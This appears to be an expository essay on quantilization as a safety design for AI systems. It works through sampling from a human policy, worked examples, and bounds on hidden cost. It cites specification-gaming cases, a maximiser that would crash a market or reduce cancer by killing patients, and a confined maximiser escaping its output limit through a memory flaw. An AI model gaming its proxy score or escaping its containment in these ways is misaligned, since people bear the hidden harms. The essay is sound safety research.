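# Quantilizing from a human policy: capability beyond the human, and how far to trust it

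## What it means to quantilize from a human policy

A quantilizer is a design for an AI system that ranks the actions a person might take in a situation by how well they serve a stated goal, then picks one at random from the top of the ranking. It is a compromise between two simpler designs. An imitator does roughly what people do, so it has their limits as well as their restraint. A maximiser takes the highest-scoring action, which can far exceed human performance but can also be something nobody had in mind when they defined the score. Quantilization is meant to gain some of the maximiser's performance while staying close to the imitator's behaviour, and a single number, q, sets the balance between them.

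### The human policy and the score

*Agents and Devices* (2018), a paper on what makes a system an agent, gives the standard definition of a policy as a probability distribution over actions given the past, meaning everything the agent has seen and done. A human policy is this distribution for a particular person. For example, when a customer complains about a broken kettle, a shop clerk's policy might give a 60% probability to apologising, 30% to offering a refund, and 10% to handing over a free replacement.

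Nobody has such a table for a real person, so anyone who wants a human policy has to estimate it, either from recordings of people doing the task or from a model that predicts what they would do next. The size of an "action" also matters, although the definition works equally for a keystroke, a reply to a customer, or a plan for the whole year.

The distribution a quantilizer draws from is called its base distribution. The mathematics doesn't require it to come from people, but from here on it is always the human policy or a learned model of it.

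The other ingredient is a proxy utility, a stated score that captures part of what matters about a task, since a designer usually can't write down everything. For the clerk, this might be the chance that the customer comes back. What the proxy leaves out is sometimes harmless, but Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, recalls some well-known cases where it wasn't. A system playing the racing game CoastRunners ran up its score by circling one spot to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that an evolutionary algorithm selected for walking speed grew long legs and fell over, which briefly produced a high velocity. Researchers use the term specification gaming for doing well on the stated goal while doing poorly on the intended one.

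An action's hidden cost is the harm it does that the proxy doesn't count. If an action a has proxy utility U(a) and hidden cost c(a), its actual value to people is U(a) − c(a). Carey writes the same quantity as U plus an "implicit reward", which is negative for hidden harms and can be positive for unstated benefits. The system has access only to U. If it also had access to c, there would be no reason to quantilize, because it should then maximise U − c.

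### The sampling procedure

Given a base distribution, a proxy utility and a fraction q between 0 and 1, a q-quantilizer works like this:

1. Take every action the base distribution allows, with its probability.
2. Score each action by the proxy utility it would bring on average, and sort from best to worst.
3. Go down the list from the top, adding up the probabilities, and stop when the total reaches q.
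4. Discard everything below that point and draw one action at random from what remains, keeping the remaining actions in their original proportions.

The fraction q is a share of probability, not a share of the actions on the list. Many illustrations obscure this by using equally likely actions, so the clerk's case is a clearer example. Suppose q = 0.2, and replacements bring back the most customers, refunds fewer, and apologies the fewest. Replacements take up 10 of the 20 percentage points available. Refunds have a base probability of 30%, but only 10 points remain, so the cut falls partway through them. Dividing by 0.2 makes the probabilities sum to one, so the quantilizer offers a replacement half the time, a refund half the time, and never just apologises. In Carey's general formula, where D(a) is the base probability of action a, the quantilizer takes a with probability D(a)/q if it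 ranks above the cut and 0 if it ranks below, and the action on the cut gets the remaining probability.

A human-like system that gave a replacement for one in ten complaints now gives one for half of them. This factor of five is the replacement's probability ratio, which is how many times more likely an action is under the quantilizer than under the base distribution. For the refund, the ratio is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7. No action's ratio can exceed 1/q, and most of the theory depends on this limit. The system picks at random inside the top slice to maintain the limit. If it took the best action there instead, an action that a person takes once in a million times could become a certainty.

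A quantilizer's strength is 1/q, so a 0.1-quantilizer has strength 10 and a 0.01-quantilizer has strength 100. Strength measures optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the method favours a high proxy score over what the person would have done anyway.

In most real settings nobody can list all the actions, but sampling them is enough. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes quantilization in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021) as "optimization but less so". An optimising agent might look at 1,000 possible courses of action and take the best one, while a quantilizing agent might choose at random from the best 100. If the 1,000 are random samples from the human policy, the result is close to a 0.1-quantilizer. Likely actions appear many times among the samples and unlikely ones seldom or never, so the agent doesn't need to weight them by probability.

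### The two extremes

At q = 1 the top slice is the whole distribution, so the ranking makes no difference and the system samples its actions directly from the base distribution. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey (2019) therefore treats imitation as a kind of quantilization rather than an alternative to it.

As q shrinks toward 0, the slice narrows until only the top-scoring action is left. The system then picks the best action in the support of the base distribution, which is the set of actions with a probability above zero, whereas an unrestricted maximiser can pick any action. An action the person would never take has a base probability of zero, and dividing zero by q still gives zero, so the system never takes it either. Restricting the system to the support may give only limited protection, because a person's policy may put some tiny probability on a great many strange actions,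 and the system can select them if q is small enough.

Quantilizing can change behaviour very little when the person is predictable. If the clerk apologises 99% of the time, all other responses together have a probability of 1%, and a 0.1-quantilizer can raise that to at most 10%. It still apologises at least 90% of the time, however much better the alternatives score. The same q can change behaviour a great deal for a person whose choices vary widely, so q limits the departure from the human policy but does not determine how large the departure will be.

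### Where the idea came from

Jessica Taylor proposed the design as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The forum index page *Quantilization* dates her first post on it to 28 September 2015. Her 2015 paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, appeared at a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

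Taylor criticised the expected utility maximiser, which the field commonly uses as its model of an ideal agent. The abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* announcement reprints, gives the example of a maximiser told to win money on the stock market. If its utility function counts only the winnings, it ignores whether it crashes the market. One old remedy is to build a satisficer, an agent that stops searching once it finds an action that is good enough. But "good enough" sets only a minimum, so the agent can meet it by taking the most extreme action available or by building a maximiser to do the job.

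Quantilization makes the idea precise and partly escapes this objection, because an action must be reasonably likely under the base distribution as well as score highly. Taylor left open what that distribution should be. One option is to weight actions by how likely a human is to perform them. MIRI wrote in its announcement that such a system would behave like "a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer". It would seek new and useful outcomes, but the human weighting would keep it closer to ordinary ones.

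MIRI gives the example of a system whose task is to cure cancer. One way to bring down cancer rates is to make sure people die of some other disease first. If the goal is stated carelessly, this plan could score very well, and a maximiser would choose it. A quantilizer with a base distribution of human actions is unlikely to choose it, because the plan is very improbable under that distribution. It is also unlikely to delegate the work to a maximiser, provided that people would seldom do that.

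"Unlikely" here means only that a plan has low probability under the base distribution, regardless of how bad the plan is. Under a 0.1-quantilizer, a bad plan with a base probability of one in a million can rise to one in 100,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the plan is and whether the one-in-a-million figure was right.

The entry *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something practical to build. That seems a little harsh on the procedure itself, since anyone with an imitator of people and a way to score its outputs can run it. The hard part is knowing whether the imitator and the score can be trusted as much as the procedure requires.

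### A shopkeeper with a hundred plans

In a made-up example, a shopkeeper is choosing a business plan for the year. She is equally likely to adopt any of 100 plans, which have profits of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. Profit is the proxy utility. Ninety-nine of the plans are honest and do no hidden harm. The most profitable plan is a fraud that does 1,000 worth of harm, none of which appears in the accounts.

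Left to herself (q = 1), the shopkeeper makes an average profit of (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5. She picks the fraud one time in a hundred, so the expected hidden cost is 1,000/100 = 10, and the net expected value is 50.5 − 10 = 40.5. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 draws from the 50 most profitable plans, those with profits from 51 to 100. Their average is 75.5, and the fraud is now one plan in 50, for an expected hidden cost of 20. The same sums for smaller q give the following:

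| q | Plans kept | Average profit | Expected hidden cost | Net expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 100 | 50.5 | 1,000/100 = 10 | 40.5 |
| 0.5 | 51 to 100 | 75.5 | 1,000/50 = 20 | 55.5 |
| 0.1 | 91 to 100 | 95.5 | 1,000/10 = 100 | −4.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 only | 100 | 1,000/1 = 1,000 | −900 |

The mild quantilizer uses only the shopkeeper's own plans and does better than her by 15, even after accounting for a doubled risk of fraud. The 0.1-quantilizer makes nearly twice her profit, but its risk of fraud makes it worse than doing nothing. The 0.01-quantilizer commits the fraud every time.

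It helps to see why the net value rises and then collapses. Whenever q leaves a whole number of plans, the average profit is 100.5 − 50q and the expected hidden cost is 10/q, so the net expected value is

100.5 − 50q − 10/q.

However small q gets, the system cannot earn more than the best plan on the list, so profit can rise by at most 49.5 from its starting point of 50.5. The cost term grows in proportion to the strength, and going from q = 1 to q = 0.01 multiplies it by a hundred. Net value peaks at about 55.8, near q = 0.45. At q = 0.2 the quantilizer is worth exactly as much as the shopkeeper, 40.5, and below that it is worth less, so she should run the shop herself.

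Someone who knew about the fraud could work this out in advance, but they could also just remove the plan from the list. The person setting q normally sees only the average profits, which increase with each row of the table.

The example also disadvantages the quantilizer by putting the harmful plan at the top of the ranking. If the fraud were instead the plan with a profit of 60, it would still be among the 50 plans kept at q = 0.5, and the net value would still be 55.5. At q = 0.1 the fraud would be excluded, and the quantilizer would earn 95.5 with no hidden cost. So selecting harder makes the outcome worse when the harmful actions are also the high-scoring ones. There is some reason to expect that they often will be, since cutting a corner that the score ignores is a common way to raise the score, but this depends on the task and the proxy rather than on quantilizers themselves.

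### Two questions

Byrnes raised both questions in the comments under his 2021 post, which explains Vanessa Kosoy's search for mathematical guarantees that a learning system will be safe. In one of her schemes, an AI watches a person work at a keyboard, learns that person's policy, and then takes over for short stretches by quantilizing from it. A commenter had suggested, half joking, that safety for systems that only imitate humans is a different problem from alignment, which is roughly the problem of getting an AI to act as people would want.

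Byrnes answered that a quantilizer drawing on a person's behaviour imitates people in one sense but is "also superhuman", at least modestly, with the degree depending on how hard it selects. This claim about capability needs an explanation of how a system can outperform the person whose actions it draws on, and by how much.

Byrnes also thought that an exact copy of a person's mind ought to count as aligned with that person, and that a quantilizer working from the person's policy seemed to belong in the same category. But he recalled a remark by Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, that an AI is aligned only in certain circumstances and at certain levels of power. He therefore asked whether an observer should become less confident in the system's alignment as it quantilizes harder. Confidence here is a judgement about whether the hidden cost, which people can't see, will stay tolerable.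 Byrnes added that he did not personally accept the quantilization picture.

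## The argument that such a system imitates humans and can still exceed them

People's performance varies. A novelist writes some pages that are much better than her usual work, and a system that imitates her accurately will occasionally write pages that good. A quantilizer writes them far more often. It is still imitating her, because every action it takes is one she might have taken, but its average result can be well above hers. This is the reasoning behind Byrnes's claim about capability. Carey likewise says that a quantilizer can surpass the average performance of human demonstrations while diverging from them only to a limited degree. MIRI calls a quantilizer based on human actions "potentially more useful than a digitized human".

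"Superhuman" here can mean more reliable (the system fails less often than a person), higher quality (its typical result is better), or faster. Reliability and quality come from selection, so they depend on q. Speed comes from the computer, so a system can have it even at q = 1.

### Reliability

Suppose people use a joystick to steer a robot through making coffee, and they succeed half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 draws only from the successful attempts, so in theory it always makes the coffee. More generally, if a person succeeds with probability p and the score ranks every success above every failure, a q-quantilizer succeeds with probability p/q, or with certainty if q ≤ p.

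When the person is already good at the task, the system therefore needs little optimization to become reliable. For someone who succeeds 90% of the time, q = 0.9 is enough to remove the failures. The strength is then 1/0.9, so the probability of any action, harmful or not, rises by at most about 11%.

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes how an imitator can become more reliable without a score. People give different answers to the same question, and a computer that always gives the average of their answers does better than the average person, because individual errors partly cancel. But this works only for an imitator that averages. A quantilizer at q = 1 samples at random from the human policy, so it makes mistakes exactly as often as the person it imitates.

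### Quality

How much better the typical result gets depends on how much the person's results vary. If we assume for convenience that the scores of her possible actions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the average of the top fraction q lies φ(z)/q standard deviations above her own average, where z is the cut-off with a fraction q above it and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. For q = 0.1, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.1755, so the average of the top tenth is 1.75 standard deviations above her own average.

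The table applies this to an invented fundraiser whose letters bring in £1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of £200. The last column gives the bits of selection, log2(1/q), which is the number of times one must halve the distribution to reach the top fraction q.

| q | Gain in standard deviations | Average per letter | Strength (1/q) | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | £1,000 | 1 | 0 |
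| 0.5 | 0.80 | £1,160 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | £1,350 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | £1,530 | 100 | 6.6 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | £1,670 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | £1,990 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |

Setting q = 0.1 already gives a little over a third of the largest gain in the table. Going from there to q = 0.01 multiplies the strength by ten and adds about 0.9 standard deviations, while going from 0.001 to one in a million multiplies it by a thousand and adds less than 1.6. For small q, the gain grows roughly with the square root of the number of bits. The strength is also the most by which the probability of a harmful letter can be multiplied. In the last row of the table, the fundraiser's income has not quite doubled, but a fraudulent appeal that she would write once in a million times could be the only letter the system ever sends.

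This conclusion depends heavily on assuming a bell curve. The shopkeeper's plans had a maximum possible result, so stronger selection stopped helping even sooner. In research or investment, a few results may be worth more than all the others together, and selection then raises the average much more. If the chance of a result bigger than x falls in proportion to 1/x², a quantilizer's average result is the person's average multiplied by the square root of the quantilizer's strength, so a strength of 100 makes results ten times as good on average. "Modestly superhuman" is therefore a fair description of quantilizing when human results cluster around an average, but it may be an understatement when they don't.

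Luck reduces the gain. A quantilizer ranks actions by the score it expects them to bring, so it can select a better letter but not a day when donors happen to feel generous. If half the variance in the fundraiser's income is luck, the spread in the letters' expected income is smaller than the spread in actual income by a factor of √2, and the gain at q = 0.1 drops from £350 to about £250. Failures caused by bad luck after the choice also limit the gain in reliability.

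The system also needs a score that recognises good work. That may be easier to get than a model that produces good work directly, because people can often judge things they couldn't have made. Cunningham attributes this to tacit knowledge, which people use when judging but can't put into words. He cites a model trained on human ratings of summaries. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, but he warns that the comparison may be unfair because the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters were told to reward.

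All of these gains are relative to the person whose policy the system draws on, who may be ordinary. Cunningham distinguishes four grades of superhuman performance. In the weakest, the computer's error is no larger than the average person's. In the next, it is no larger than the error of everyone's averaged answer. A strongly superhuman system does at least as well as the best single person, and a "super-strong" one matches whoever is best at each question. He thinks imitation can easily reach the lower three grades by reducing noise and combining different people's expertise. Some game-playing agents have become stronger than the human play they learned from. But in 2023 he found little clear evidence of superhuman performance from imitation, partly because many tests use human answers as the truth and so couldn't detect it.

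Quantilizing a single person's policy is a slow way to reach the higher of these grades. Suppose the fundraiser is exactly average among her colleagues, and the standard deviation across her own letters is half that across her colleagues' averages. At q = 0.01, the system exceeds her average by 2.67 of her standard deviations, or 1.33 of theirs, which puts it ahead of about 91% of them. Matching the best of a thousand colleagues would take a strength (1/q) of several billion, so it would be far easier to imitate a better fundraiser.

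A model of many people can start from a higher level. Cunningham points out that people tend to write about what they know, so a language model that predicts the typical answer to each question will discuss water like a hydrologist and insects like an entomologist, though it will also discuss astrology like an astrologer. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considers building a quantilizer on such a model by asking it how a good person would accomplish a task. Sampling once gives something no more powerful than a random good person. Asking for an "extremely capable" person raises the level without any selection, but also raises the odds of bad outcomes. If that person is a biologist, selecting among many samples can then yield the same biologist on the best day of their life, or a biologist more capable than any now alive.

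Jermyn suspects that training a bigger model for longer would be a better use of computing than quantilizing. The simplest construction draws 1/q samples and keeps the best, so the computing it needs grows in proportion to 1/q, while the bits of selection grow only with the logarithm of 1/q. With 100 samples, the best one lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, close to the 2.67 of an exact 0.01-quantilizer, but the system discards the other 99. One commenter on the post replied that developers could train a second model on the selected outputs, so that they would do the selection once instead of at every use.

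### Speed

A computer may be able to run a model of a person much faster than the person can think, and Byrnes suggested that a quantilizer might be very superhuman in speed even if it is only modestly so in other ways. Carey, in *When to use quantilization*, thought that pure imitation could offer little beyond speed. He wrote that projects such as emulating a brain in software, or splitting a hard question into small parts that people or models of people can answer, basically can't produce superhuman quality.

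The distinction is less sharp once there is a score, because a fast system can use the time it saves to produce more outputs and select among them. If it writes a hundred letters in the time the fundraiser takes to write one, it can send all hundred at her usual standard or send only the best. A person given a hundred times as long would probably produce better work too.

Speed adds risk even without selection. Suppose a shop clerk answers 40 complaints a day and makes a disastrous decision once in a million. On average that is one disaster in 25,000 working days, which is longer than anyone's career. A perfect copy that answers 40,000 complaints a day will average one every 25 days. Although the copy does no selection (q = 1), its expected hidden cost per day is a thousand times the clerk's. A 0.001-quantilizer working at the clerk's pace could increase that cost by at most the same factor.

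The copy is exactly as safe as the clerk on each complaint. If the hidden costs are small and repairable, such as the odd unnecessary refund, they grow in proportion to the useful work, so the trade-off is no worse than before. But for irreversible harm, the number of chances for it to happen is what matters. One can therefore infer little about total risk from q without also knowing how many decisions the system will make.

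### Tasks beyond the human range

People want advanced AI to do many things that nobody does by chance. The standard example is curing cancer, which is awkward for quantilizers because MIRI uses it to illustrate their safety. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose a perverse plan because a human is unlikely to choose it, but any given researcher is also extremely unlikely to find a real cure. If her chance of finding one is one in a billion, a 0.001-quantilizer can raise it to at most one in a million, because it can make any plan, good or bad, at most 1,000 times more likely. Jermyn similarly says that a system that samples once from a human model is very unlikely to take over the world and equally unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry.

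The best reply is that curing a disease takes many ordinary actions, such as reading a paper, designing an experiment, or discarding a result that looks wrong. A quantilizer could do each of them as well as a researcher does in the best 1% of her attempts, and after a year it might have achieved something no person has. I think this reply succeeds on capability but gives up some of the safety.

A sequence of a hundred such actions is far rarer than one in a hundred, and selecting at every step loosens the limit on the whole sequence.

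Much simpler tasks pose the same difficulty if they are long. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a person has a 50% chance of getting each one right. She will complete the task about once in a million tries (2^20), so a quantilizer that picks whole attempts needs a strength of about a million to succeed reliably.

That figure assumes she can't tell when a step has gone wrong, but people usually can. If she notices each failure and gets up to five tries at every step, she passes a given step 97% of the time and finishes the whole task 53% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 then has enough successes to draw from. The hard cases are therefore long tasks whose mistakes stay hidden until the end, such as a drug programme in which an early error shows up only in the final trial.

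### How much variation there is to select from

A quantilizer selects among the actions a person might take, so it has little to work with if her actions are predictable. Given enough detail about her, such as her mood and memories, a good predictor might predict her next action with near certainty, leaving almost nothing to select from. If the predictor accounts for 96% of the variance in the fundraiser's letters, the remaining standard deviation is a fifth of the original, and the gain at q = 0.01 falls from about £530 a letter to about £110. A worse predictor leaves more variation, but that variation reflects the predictor's limitations more than anything about the person.

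Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has offered a tentative answer. A person often fails to follow a plan because it never occurred to her, not because she judged it to be bad. A designer could therefore vary the person's starting point and ask the model what she would do in each case. She might see the options in a different order, feel slightly warmer or colder, or have just thought of a random word. The spread of her predicted responses becomes the base distribution.

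Shah concedes that this can go wrong. For example, changing the temperature is a poor idea if the human is deciding whether to wear a jacket. He expects the approach to work in most cases, perhaps with different variations for different kinds of task. Varying the conditions does restore a real spread of human behaviour, but it makes the human policy partly the designer's creation, because someone has to decide which variations are harmless. The gain in quality depends on how much those variations change what the human does.

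A quantilizer can also do worse than the person it imitates if the imitation is poor. Suppose a person and an AI can both solve a Sudoku, but the AI can't do it by her methods. A model trained to imitate her may copy how her answers look without learning the reasoning behind them. If the puzzle has 50 empty cells and the model fills each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the rest, it completes the puzzle about once in 200 attempts. At 70% per cell, it does so about once in 56 million. A quantilizer based on this model will usually fail at a puzzle that the person finds easy, unless it selects from an extremely small top fraction of the model's attempts.

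One remedy is to teach the AI to solve the puzzle with methods a person could follow, so that it can find human-like solutions. Another is to replace the strict limit on every action's probability ratio with a penalty on the average distance from human behaviour. The AI can then solve the puzzle in its own way, but it may also make some actions vastly more likely than the person would. Better imitators make the Sudoku problem less serious, but they also make people look more predictable, which increases the need for something like Shah's variations.

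### A maximiser with a few bits of output

A critic on the AI Alignment Forum has argued that quantilizers are nothing new, because a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect maximiser that can output only log2(1/q) bits. For example, suppose we number 1,024 samples drawn from the base distribution. A maximiser with ten bits of output can name any of them, so it names the best. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 picks from the top 1,024th of the distribution, which is about one sample on this list, so its result is about as good.

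The critic's version covers strategies in general and works in both directions, up to a small constant number of bits. If a strategy takes n bits to describe, and random strategies tend to be simple, then about one random strategy in 2^n will carry it out. A quantilizer that selects slightly harder than one in 2^n will do at least as well. In the other direction, a maximiser can reach a strategy in the top 2^−n by naming its position in a fixed pseudo-random sequence of strategies, which takes roughly n bits. The critic counted quantilization as a failure because researchers at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and had generally not been satisfied.

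The equivalence seems right, but the verdict doesn't follow from it, because what a given number of bits can achieve depends on the base distribution. If the base distribution consists of random signals to a humanoid robot's motors, nearly all of them make it twitch on the floor, and twenty bits of selection, less than three characters of ordinary text, won't find one that makes it fetch coffee. If the distribution instead consists of people steering the robot by joystick, half of the attempts already succeed. A 0.25-quantilizer then amounts to a human imitator plus two bits of selection, which is a choice among four things the people might have done, so nearly all of its competence comes from them.

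The two systems are also equivalent only in their outputs. A powerful maximiser confined to two bits might find some other way to affect the world, such as exploiting a physical flaw in the computer's memory, while a program that draws four samples and sorts them has no means of doing so.

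## Theorems about a single choice: what the quantile guarantees

Taylor (2015) proved that a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the human's. The result covers a single choice from the true human policy, and it holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

### The bound on hidden cost

The first of the proof's two steps, which Carey states as a lemma, is to show that no action's probability ratio exceeds 1/q. By the sampling formula, the ratio is 1/q above the cut and zero below it, so only the action on the cut needs checking. The count stopped at this action, so its base probability and those of all the actions above it add up to at least q. Dividing them by q gives a total of at least 1, so the probability left over for this action is at most D(a)/q.

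The second step assumes that hidden costs are never negative. Write Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, and k for the human's expected hidden cost. Replacing each Q(a) with the larger number D(a)/q can then only increase the total:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = k/q.

The shopkeeper's fraud reaches the k/q limit because it is her most profitable plan. If hidden harm is unrelated to the score, its expected value stays at k however small q gets. Someone who knows only k can't tell how harm and score are related, so they have to plan for k/q.

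The same argument limits the probability of any class of bad actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. If the heap has a thousand apples, a random pick has a 0.1% chance of being rotten, and nobody has to inspect each apple. If the pick is random among the hundred shiniest, the risk is at most 1%. Picking the shiniest apple could raise it to 100%.

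### Why no strategy with the same guarantee scores higher

Suppose a designer requires that the expected hidden harm never exceed 1/q times the human's, whichever actions turn out to be harmful. A strategy can guarantee this only if it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the human does. If it exceeded that ratio for one action, and all the harm came from that action, the expected harm would exceed the limit.

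The designer's demand therefore caps the probability of each action a at D(a)/q. The strategy with the highest expected proxy utility under these caps gives the best action by proxy utility as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. A quantilizer does this, so no strategy with the same worst-case guarantee has a higher expected proxy utility, which is Taylor's optimality theorem.

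In the shop clerk example with q = 0.2, the cap on free replacements is 0.1/0.2 = 50%, and the quantilizer uses all of it. A system that always gave a refund would also respect the caps, since its ratio is 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3, but it would win back fewer customers than an even mix of replacements and refunds.

Always taking the same action is much riskier when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. The human's probability of choosing any exact angle is zero, so there is no limit on the probability ratio of a system that always picks the same angle. Carey points out that this also applies to algorithms that choose the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to people, so their worst case is unbounded.

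Removing the very top of the ranking, where errors in the score seem most likely, doesn't improve the guarantee. If the quantilizer samples between, say, the 90th and 99th percentiles, the harm could still be at the 95th. The guarantee even gets slightly worse, because the same total probability falls on fewer actions and the ratio rises from 10 to about 11. Trimming the top makes sense only for a designer who knows something about where the harm is.

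### When the score also leaves out good things

A proxy can miss benefits as well as harms. Carey covers both with the implicit reward, I(a), which is the part of an action's value that the proxy leaves out, and assumes only that the human's average implicit reward is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher may leave things out of the instructions, provided that the teacher's own behaviour demonstrates them. A quantilizer's guarantee then depends on how high or low the implicit reward of a single action can be.

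**Limited benefits, unlimited harms.** Suppose no action has an unstated benefit greater than b. The shortfall b − I(a) is then never negative, so one can treat it as a hidden cost and apply the 1/q bound. The human's average shortfall is at most b + k, so the quantilizer's is at most (b + k)/q, and its expected true value is at least

E_Q[U] − k/q − b(1 − q)/q.

With b = 0, this is Taylor's original guarantee. Unstated benefits weaken the guarantee because they can offset harms in the human's average. For k = 1 and q = 0.1, the possible loss is 10 if b = 0 but 100 if b = 10. Carey shows that some quantilizer still has the best guarantee of any strategy, if pure imitation counts as a quantilizer with q = 1.

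**Limited harms, unlimited benefits.** In this case, either imitation or maximisation gives the best guarantee. Suppose the shopkeeper's uncounted harms and benefits average out to a loss of 10, and any plan might do unlimited uncounted good. The table shows the net value each strategy can guarantee.

| Largest harm a plan can do | Imitation | q = 0.5 | Maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40.5 | 45.5 | 70 |
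| 1,000 | 40.5 | −924.5 | −900 |

The quantilizer does so badly because all 50 plans it keeps might do the maximum harm, while the 50 it drops do enough good to bring her average back to −10. Carey's proof shows that no strategy can guarantee more than the better of imitation and maximisation. The theorem as printed is that no strategy can guarantee more than imitation or more than maximisation. The first row is a counterexample, because maximisation guarantees more than imitation there.

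If there is no limit on either unstated harm or unstated good, only exact imitation of the human policy has any guarantee. A system that departs from that policy must take some action more often than the human and another less often. Suppose the first action does enormous harm and the second does enormous good, in amounts that cancel out in the human's average. The system's average can then be arbitrarily bad. For example, suppose the shopkeeper's most profitable plan does a million of unstated harm and her least profitable plan does a million of unstated good, so the two cancel out in her average. The 0.5-quantilizer never picks the good plan and picks the harmful one 2% of the time, for an expected loss of 20,000.

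A general-purpose agent fits this last case best. Its actions have long chains of consequences that nobody thought to score, and these can be extremely good or extremely bad. According to MIRI, Taylor had already found that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

The case with limited benefits is more realistic for a narrow task, such as processing invoices, where a modest improvement on the human is enough. The human must still include everything important in either the score or the demonstrations, and the system must not displace rare actions that do much unnoticed good. Taylor also suggested a "targeted-impact" version, which aims for low impact within a specified domain instead of everywhere.

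### A game against an adversary

Kosoy treats the choice of a strategy as a two-player game. The agent chooses a distribution over actions, and an adversary assigns each action a hidden cost. The adversary can choose any costs that keep the human's expected hidden cost at or below k. The agent's payoff is its expected proxy utility minus its expected hidden cost.

The adversary does best by putting the whole cost on the action whose probability the agent has raised the most. If that action's ratio is r, the agent's expected hidden cost is kr. The agent should therefore maximise

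E[U] − k × (its largest probability ratio).

By the optimality theorem, quantilizing with q = 1/r is the best strategy for any given largest ratio r. A quantilizer's ratio is the same for every action above the cut, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one of them over another.

Kosoy suggests setting k to the average amount by which the proxy overstates the true value of the human's actions, counting the overstatement as zero for any action the proxy undervalues. The value of the game is then a lower bound on the true expected value, even if some actions have unlimited benefits that the proxy leaves out.

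This is consistent with Carey's result for the unbounded case because the two start from different information. Carey assumes only that the human's uncounted harms and benefits add up to a net loss of at most k. A net loss of 10 could mean harms of 10 and no benefits, or harms of 1,000,000 and benefits of 999,990. Kosoy's k is the gross harm, so it would be 10 in the first case and 1,000,000 in the second. A designer who knows the gross harm can use the 1/q bound regardless of the benefits. For a general-purpose agent, however, the gross harm is very hard to estimate and may be so large that multiplying it by 1/q gives a useless guarantee.

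### How hard to select

Knowing k, one can choose q by maximising the guaranteed value, which is the mean proxy utility of the top fraction q minus k/q. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with the human's average at zero, and k is 0.01 standard deviations. In standard deviations, the guarantee is as follows:

| q | Mean proxy | Largest hidden cost (k/q) | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
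| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.026 | 2.32 | 0.38 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The best q is about 0.026. For the fundraiser, whose letters have a standard deviation of £200, this k means £2 of hidden harm per letter. At q = 0.026 the system raises an average of £1,465 per letter, and the guaranteed average after hidden harm is £1,388. At q = 0.001 the guarantee falls to minus £327.

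There is a simple rule for finding the best cut-off without trying different values of q. Let t be the score at the cut. The best t is the one for which

E[max(U − t, 0)] = k,

where the average is over the human policy. In words, the designer sets the bar so that the average amount by which the human's actions clear it, counting those below it as zero, equals the human's expected hidden cost. The guaranteed value is then t itself.

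To see why, note that the top fraction has a mean score of t plus its average excess over t, which is E[max(U − t, 0)]/q. Subtracting k/q gives the guarantee:

t + (E[max(U − t, 0)] − k)/q.

When the rule holds, the bracket is zero, which leaves a guarantee of t. No strategy can guarantee more, because the adversary could give each action a hidden cost of max(U − t, 0). The adversary is allowed to do this because, under the rule, the human's average cost is then k. Every action that scored above t is then worth t, and every other action is worth its own score, so no action is worth more than t.

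In the shopkeeper's case, k is 10 and the rule gives t ≈ 55.8. She should keep the 45 plans that earn more than this, so q = 0.45, and the guaranteed net value is 55.8. This matches the peak in the earlier example exactly, because the fraud is among the plans she keeps and so the worst case actually happens.

By the same rule, if the human's average score is less than k above the lowest score on the list, t falls below every action's score and the best choice is q = 1, which means not quantilizing at all. This happens, for instance, when every action scores about the same, because departing from the human then adds risk for almost no gain.

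The best strength depends heavily on how human results are distributed. Suppose a research project is always worth at least 1, and the chance that it is worth more than x is 1/x². The average project is then worth 2. With k = 0.01, the rule gives t = 100 and q = 0.0001, so the best strength is 10,000 and the guarantee is 50 times the human average. If scores are normally distributed and k is 0.01 standard deviations, the best strength is only 38.

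Underestimating k is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the fundraiser's system assumes £2 of hidden harm per letter when the true figure is £20, it uses q = 0.026 and its guarantee falls to £695, below the £980 she is worth on her own. If it assumes £20 when the true figure is £2, it uses q = 0.18 and still guarantees £1,279.

### Setting q from measured error

In practice, nobody knows k. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen argues that a limit on hidden cost is a poor way to choose q, because designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost would be too much. He proposes calculating the optimization strength from how reliable the proxy is.

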